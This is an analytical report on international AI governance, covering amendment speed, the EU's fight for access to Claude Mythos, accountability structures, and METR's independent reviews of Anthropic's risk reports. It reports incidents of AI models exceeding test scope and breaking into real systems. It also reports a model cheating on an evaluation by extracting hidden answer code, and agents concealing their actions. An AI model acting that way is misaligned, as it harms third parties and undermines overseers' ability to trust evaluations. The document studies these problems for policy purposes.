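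Mauricio Baker, whose work the review covers, argues more optimistically that verifying an AI agreement could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. The review also reports two difficulties with this approach. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and a leaked model has no real nuclear equivalent because, unlike a stolen bomb, it can be copied without limit.

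The political history is probably more useful than the inspection methods. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one study in the review, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. An AI agreement that preserved the present American lead would probably meet the same objection from China.

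## How the parts connect and how fast the rules can change

In the ozone system, one treaty connects the expert panels to the meeting that can tighten the limits, but the AI institutions have no such treaty. Different groups of governments founded them for different purposes, so each connection depends on a separate law, a regular practice or goodwill.

### Which connections bind anyone

The table sorts the main connections by how firm they are. A legal duty is a connection that the law requires. In a routine exchange, information passes regularly but nobody has to act on it. A hope is a connection that would be useful but that no rule or regular practice supports.

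| Connection | Type | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports a serious incident to the EU's AI Office | Legal duty | The office may investigate |
| The Council of Europe's treaty shapes EU law | Legal duty once the treaty is in force | The EU has to keep its protections in line with the treaty |
| Treaty members tell one another about AI risks | Legal duty once the treaty is in force, but only "as appropriate" | Nothing |
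| The UN's scientific panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue | Routine exchange | Nothing |
| The UN panel draws on the International AI Safety Report | Routine exchange | Nothing |
| Safety institutes share testing methods | Routine exchange | Nothing |
| A safety institute warns a regulator about a model | Hope | Nothing |
| The OECD's incident records lead institutes to write new tests | Hope | Nothing |
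| Public research programmes give the institutes better methods | Hope | Nothing |
| WAICO and the safety institutes agree on common tests | Hope | Nothing |

Only the developer's duty to report applies today, because the treaty is not yet in force.

A bad test result from a safety institute does not oblige a regulator to act. The EU comes closest to an exception, since its AI Office both tests models and regulates them. Even there, the Commission does not have to act on an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. In a country with no AI regulator, the institute can only tell ministers, who would need some other power to act on the result.

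The UN's panel and Dialogue are formally better connected, because governments hear the panel's findings every year, but governments do not have to respond. Requiring a reply would be a small burden on governments. The co-chairs could list the panel's main findings and record which governments intended to act on each one. This would not force any government to adopt a policy, but it would show which findings no government planned to act on.

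The treaty's clause on sharing information is broader than its other duties. According to the Council of Europe's official text, it covers risks that arise in research, and the exemption for systems not yet in use does not override it. Once the treaty is in force, a government that learned of a dangerous model still in the laboratory would have some duty to consider telling the other members, though the words "as appropriate" give it wide discretion not to tell them.

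### Anchors and hooks

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit published jointly with Microsoft, proposes a method for finding connections between governance instruments. Users place each instrument on a grid. The rows run from broad declarations through laws to technical standards, and the columns are subjects such as transparency or safety. They then look for clusters and gaps, and draw lines between instruments that could support each other. An "anchor" is an instrument that provides a foundation for others. A "hook" builds from an anchor into another subject or row.

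Tanner, Belle and colleagues discuss the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Brookings, 2026). They explain that it can be an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risk, or a hook when somebody connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

A developer that has described in its Hiroshima report how it tests models before release could reuse much of that description in the documents the AI Act requires. This would save the developer work and let the Commission check whether the two accounts match. But Hiroshima reporting would still be voluntary, even when the information in it is reused to meet the AI Act's binding requirements.

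The wording that links one agreement to another also affects how quickly the linked rules can change. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal reference point. The Council of Europe's treaty copies that definition almost word for word. If the OECD revised it, the treaty's version would stay the same until every party to the treaty accepted an amendment. The drafters could instead have referred to "the OECD's current definition", so that any revision would apply automatically. But the OECD's members could then change the legal duties of countries outside the OECD.

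The participants also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as foundations that the label is no longer useful. This is a real risk, since the toolkit's list of layers grew from eight to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. One participant wanted to separate technical interoperability from legal compatibility. Two countries can use the same file format for incident reports and still have a political disagreement about which incidents a company must report.

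Mapping is most useful for reducing paperwork and finding gaps. It is a poor guide to whether a system can stop anything dangerous, because dozens of documents on a map can be well connected without requiring anyone to act.

### How fast AI capabilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

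The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they do not form one series. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which made them too short to test recent models. The new tasks are longer and harder. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

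METR reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The rough comparison gives a similar answer, since growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months. If the trend continues, tasks will be longer after *t* months by a factor of

growth = 2^(*t*/3.6)

which is about 3 after six months and 10 after a year.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

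Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to calculate the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, far below what METR's chart would suggest.

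These are good reasons not to treat the time horizon as a measure of how much office work AI can take over. They apply less to computer security, where success is easy to check because an attack either gains access or doesn't. METR's time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for rules on cyber capabilities, but a weaker one for rules on employment or persuasion.

### Who can change a rule, and how long it takes

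The last column of the table applies the 3.6-month doubling time to each procedure. Where no procedure sets a time, the table uses a recent example.

| Rule | Who decides, and how | Time needed | New ratification? | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Committee of Ministers, then every member | No limit; 20 months if acceptance took as long as the EU's ratification | Every member must accept | 47 times |
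| AI Act, compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3–6 months after the decision | No | 2–3 times |
| AI Act, main text | Parliament and the Council, by majority | About 8 months for the 2026 omnibus | No | 5 times |
| Mandate of the UN panel and Dialogue | General Assembly, without a vote in 2025 | About 7 months of talks | No | 4 times |
| Safety institutes' guidance | Members, by agreement | 5 months from general practices to detailed guidance | No | 3 times |
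| Hiroshima questionnaire | OECD, which runs it | 15 months between versions | No | 18 times |
| ASEAN's guides | Digital ministers, by consensus | 11 months between guides | No | 8 times |
| WAICO's rules | Not in the official summary | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| FATF recommendations | Members, usually by consensus | No fixed time | No | – |
| Ozone treaty, existing limits | Two-thirds of members, with majorities of both developing and other countries | At least 12 months | No | 10 times |

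The EU's compute threshold is the only binding AI rule discussed here that officials could change within six months. The institutes can also move quickly, but their guidance is not binding. The treaty is the slowest to change because no government can start applying an amendment until all of them have accepted it.

Formal procedures account for only part of the delay, because even a quick procedure saves little time if nobody is required to start it. The Commission, for example, has been slow to decide whether to update its threshold.

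Many rules do not need to change this fast. A duty to report a death or to protect a model from theft will make as much sense in five years as it does now. Numbers and test methods go out of date much sooner, so a treaty can be slow to amend without becoming obsolete if its drafters keep them out of the main text.

### Ways to update rules sooner, and their costs

A treaty could put technical details in an annex that a smaller body can revise. For example, the treaty might require governments to test frontier models for hacking ability, and the annex would specify the tests. If the body changed the tests, a government would have to follow rules it had not seen or consented to when it joined. Letting each government reject changes would preserve its consent, but developers could then look for the countries that had rejected the strictest tests.

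Technical and political questions are also hard to separate. Replacing a faulty test is mostly technical. Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP changes one number in the same annex, but it could bring universities and small companies under the law. One compromise would let the smaller body change test methods freely and move the threshold by no more than, say, a factor of two each year. A larger move would need a vote of all members.

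Automatic review dates would start the process without anyone having to call for it. One government official in the Brookings discussion described refreshing policy roughly every six months. At METR's rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about three times as long between such reviews, compared with ten times between annual ones. More frequent reviews would also give companies less certainty. For example, a developer that started planning a large data centre in January could face different rules before the building was finished.

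If a review date only requires officials to hold a review, they can leave an outdated rule in place. But if the rule expires unless they renew it, a political deadlock removes its protection. A safer design would keep the existing rule in force and require officials to publish their reasons for leaving it unchanged.

Rules could change without waiting for a meeting if test results triggered the changes. A treaty could, for instance, require developers to protect a model's weights more strictly once tests show that the model can break into a certain kind of network. The main drawback is that the tests can be wrong. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*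 (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Fast growth makes ordinary measurement errors less serious than they appear. A 20% error in a time horizon would change when a trigger takes effect by only about five weeks. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would change it by just over four months, less than most of the delays in the table. Cheating is a bigger problem because its effect may be much larger and could differ between models.

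A trigger can also fail because outsiders cannot see the evidence. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's investigation that the company had probably already crossed it.

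Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so few other people can settle the question. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate concern, but a government could not enforce a legal trigger without inspectors who had access to the confidential evidence.

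Temporary emergency measures would let an authority act before the evidence was complete. It might block a model's release for 30 days while several institutes repeated a test that had given a worrying result. Many of these orders would be mistaken. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the orders would block a safe model.

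That error rate might be tolerable for a 30-day delay but would be hard to defend for a permanent ban. The order should therefore expire unless a wider group of governments votes to extend it. Expiry also limits how long a government would have to accept another country's emergency decision without having consented to it.

### The case of Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 officials had to deal with a new dangerous capability when Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave only a vetted group access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Members found more than 10,000 in the first month, according to *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* (2026), a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An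 Anthropic representative expected rivals to have similar models within months.

Restricting the model was a sensible precaution, but it also kept out officials who needed to assess the danger. By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. It had also not used its power to designate Mythos as a systemic risk, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model of its own, so the EU's access depended on the company.

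The AI Office could not enforce the Act until 2 August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said it would then ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, officials were still 88 days from having that power.

Commission officials therefore travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access. On 1 June, Dubois and Murgia (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* that Anthropic had offered access, with the conditions still to be agreed. This was the first offer outside the United States and the United Kingdom. Both countries belong to the safety-institute network alongside the EU, but membership does not entitle an institute to models available in another member's country. According to Particle.news' *EU Escalates Push for Access to Anthropic's Cyber‑Capable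 Mythos*, Anthropic had told the EU that it would need to consult the US government before sharing the model abroad.

Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access to models, but this power may not cover a model like Claude Mythos. The law firm CMS's analysis, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, finds it unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is unavailable in the EU but is used to attack systems there. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* explains that internal use can count as putting a model on the EU market if it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU. A developer that kept the model separate from its European business could therefore argue that the Act did not apply.

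The next difficulty is testing. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that existing law already covers most of the risk and that the EU mainly lacks an AI Office able to test models' hacking abilities itself. Without its own testers, the office would have to rely largely on developers' accounts of their models.

If the office did confirm that a model was dangerous, it could order stronger safeguards in Europe, but nobody would have to warn power grid operators in Kenya or Brazil. The institutes could discuss the test at their next meeting. The UN's panel could write a brief, although its first took ten weeks. The Council of Europe's treaty would not help until it entered into force, and it would not bind the United States unless the country ratified it.

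CEPS estimates that open-source models match a frontier capability about six months after it appears. The 88 days between the hearing and the start of enforcement would take up nearly half of that time. Once anyone can download a similar model, ordering one company to withdraw its product offers much less protection.

Faster amendments would not have helped much with Mythos, because the main obstacles were access and expertise. It would have helped more if developers had a standing duty to show a new model to several safety institutes as soon as they discovered a dangerous capability, as long as the institutes had staff who could test it. The United States would have to impose that duty on Anthropic and most other frontier developers, or agree not to obstruct it.

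## Who answers to whom

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from EU officials in spring 2026, the officials could ask for an explanation but could not yet penalize the company, so it was not fully accountable to them.

Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides must accept the standards and the judge's right to apply them. By this definition, NATO's 1999 war against Serbia was only coercion, while the later trial of former president Slobodan Milošević was accountability. Accountability also works after the fact, whereas checks and balances can stop an action in advance. A safety institute that could block a model's release would be a check on the developer, but someone would still have to hold the institute accountable for its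 decisions.

People disagree about who should hold the powerful to account. In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, those with power answer to whoever gave it to them, while in their participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. The EU's AI Office does well under the first model because it belongs to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. It does less well under the second because people outside the EU have no say over it, even when its decisions affect them.

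Grant and Keohane identify seven forms of accountability. The table shows the five most relevant to relations between the parts of a layered architecture. The other two are a manager's authority over staff and member states' supervision of an organization.

| Form | Who judges | Consequence | How it could apply to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Courts and regulators | Fines, orders or criminal penalties | The AI Office fines a developer |
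| Financial | Funders | A smaller budget | A donor stops paying for the UN's scientific panel |
| Peer | Similar organizations | Less cooperation | Safety institutes stop relying on a member's tests |
| Market | Customers and investors | Lost sales or costlier capital | A business drops an agent that leaked its passwords |
| Reputational | The press and the public | Lost prestige | A company has to apologize for a breach |

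### Four relationships

Governments answer to one another mainly as peers. Once the Council of Europe's treaty is in force, its members will report to a conference that can make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. The United States and China are even less accountable to each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline lets the two governments warn each other, but it doesn't give either the right to judge the other's response.

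International institutions are more accountable than their critics often assume. Grant and Keohane point out that member states supervise them closely and control their budgets, which is more than outsiders can do to most companies. But these institutions answer mostly to powerful states, and the public is little involved. Informal networks of officials are even less accountable, because it may be unclear who gave them their powers, and members can cooperate at the expense of outsiders. No parliament oversees the network of safety institutes, although a parliament can question its own country's institute.

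Companies answer to a regulator in the EU, but in most other places they answer mainly to customers, investors and public opinion. Shareholders have little reason to object to conduct that earns money at other people's expense. Business customers will probably leave a supplier whose agent leaked their data, but they have less reason to leave one whose agent attacked someone else.

The relationship between powerful countries and weaker ones is the least equal, because holding someone to account takes power. A poor country that depends on loans may have to explain its budget to the International Monetary Fund. Very powerful states consistently face only peer pressure and reputational damage. The main exception is the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, and AI governance has nothing like it. If an American model caused harm in Kenya, the Kenyan government could raise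 the matter in the safety-institute network but could not demand the American test results.

### Blame and second checks

When several bodies share a task, each can blame another for a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations.

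The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its usual practice then. Anthropic had trained the model, which ran without the safeguards used on the company's generally released models. The institute could therefore blame the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could blame the test. But the institute published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic published an analysis in October alongside an independent report. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

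Anthropic was quicker to place the blame elsewhere after its models broke into systems during tests that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that letter. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there.

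Definitions can obscure responsibility too. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Governments may copy the definition into their own policies. The objection is fair, but the panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so it does not ignore developers altogether.

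Overlap also has an advantage, because a second body may find what the first missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across a missing set of transcripts and discovered a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

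The company, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, and it did so because an outsider was going to look at the records. This benefit of outside review depends on the outsider asking for the original evidence. A second body that reads only the first body's summary will usually repeat its mistakes.

### The UN panel and its members' funders

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times challenged the independence of the UN's scientific panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the panel had assessed. Ahmed reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

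A person has a conflict of interest when their other interests could affect their judgement, whether or not they actually do. Candidates for the AI panel have to disclose such conflicts, but the rules leave much of what happens after disclosure unsettled. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a meeting of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy in the bodies that assess climate change and biodiversity. The AI panel's founding resolution left open who would decide its policy.

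The rules also allow closer ties than those in the allegation. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and a salary links a member to a company more directly than research money from someone who once invested in it. However, readers can easily look up a member's employer but may never learn who funded the member's research.

Whether any of these ties affected the conclusions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is open to dispute. Four days before the article appeared, the panel published its brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI is unlikely to have published these findings.

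The brief is weaker evidence against subtler influence. Donors can affect which questions scientists study, for example by funding work on loss of control but not on labour rights. A severe warning about AI could even help an investor in a company that markets itself as the safe choice. Settling the matter would require knowing which members had which ties, what they wrote and whether colleagues without such ties reached the same conclusions.

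So far the consequences have affected the panel's reputation. The General Assembly could add firmer rules when it considers the panel's future in 2027.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary.

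Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

With this access, Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was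 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is less reassuring than simple agreement would have been. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve.

The reviewers could not check whether the evidence was accurate or complete. They could find flaws in Anthropic's reasoning, but not incidents that Anthropic had missed. The August report disclosed one such incident, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its previous report, so nobody could have found it by reading that report.

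### What better access added

In October Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in set categories, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

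METR published two assessments in November, after seeing far more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI research.

The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it concealed how close the company was to its own threshold.

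Better access helped METR more than the public. For the November work, METR agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the set categories announced in October, and Anthropic redacted heavily.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and the research centre where METR works also hosts some of these employees. SE Gyges thinks legal standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor.

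The point about authority is hard to answer because METR can criticize Anthropic in public, which may damage its reputation, but cannot make it change anything. The social ties are a reason for caution, though METR's reviews have not been gentle.

Even an evaluator with no such ties would lack settled methods. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too young for outsiders to "verify" safety as auditors verify accounts. More of the evidence should therefore be public, so other researchers can challenge it. Anthropic replies in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Publishing what is safe to share and giving the rest to several competing evaluators would be better than relying on one team's judgement.

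### Rules, money and complaints

Disclosure rules are the easiest remedy, but they need consequences. The UN's panel could publish its members' research funders and require a member with a tie to OpenAI to stay out of drafting a brief about the company. Banning everyone with industry funding would be harder to justify, because industry pays for so much AI research that the panel would lose many of its best candidates.

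Independent budgets would reduce the influence of individual donors. The panel relies on three governments and one private fund for funding. A fixed share of the UN's regular budget would be safer, as would a fee that all frontier developers paid into a common pool. Either arrangement would weaken financial accountability, however. If nobody can cut a body's money when it does poor work, somebody must be able to replace its leaders.

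Complaint procedures would help people whom no government represents. People harmed by a World Bank project can complain to the Bank's inspection panel if they think the Bank broke its own policies. A similar panel for AI could take complaints from, say, Kiswahili speakers about a model that an institute had tested only in English. The panel would need to judge only whether the institute had followed its published methods, not the model itself.

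Seats for affected countries would bring the participation model into the institutions that make decisions. Developing countries have real voting power under the ozone treaty, since an adjustment needs a majority of them. But a seat is of little use to a government with nobody to read the technical papers, so it should come with money for staff. Countries with frontier developers may also move important decisions elsewhere if they expect to lose votes.

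Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. OpenAI employees told Reuters about the German wiki takeover when the company had not. Legal protection should cover reports to a regulator as well as to the press, because employees may know confidential details that would be dangerous to publish. The regulator must also be able to act on those reports, or employees take a risk for nothing.

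### Amodei's proposed duties for AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed turning some voluntary commitments into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development and offered METR-style access at Anthropic straight away. The November essay outlines legislation with five elements:

1. risk assessments;
2. outside testing and auditing;
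3. evaluators inside the laboratories;
4. speed limits on AI that helps to build its successors;
5. measures to pace frontier development.

The speed limit could mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The government could also block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

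A law could give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw, which would answer one of SE Gyges's main objections. It would answer that objection fully only if the government chose the evaluators and they could report to a regulator with the power to stop a project. Otherwise a company could favour evaluators who were easy to work with.

Opponents say such duties would protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

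Part of the charge is about cost. Suppose evaluators and paperwork cost each developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but a challenger would still cross it just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders. It would therefore be sensible to help fund the challenger's first evaluations with public money.

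The effect of the speed limit depends on what "much stronger" means. If the limit applies only to models much stronger than every rival's, only the leader has to wait, and others can catch up. If it applies to any model much stronger than the company's own previous one, followers also have to wait, and the leader may keep its advantage. The first version would be hard to call protectionist, but it would do less to slow the industry as a whole.

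Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives critics better grounds for suspicion. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and set what he calls an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. Companies would have to explain more under such a law but would rarely face consequences. The November proposal would avoid that problem only if the government could use the kind of incomplete evidence that evaluators can provide to block a training run.
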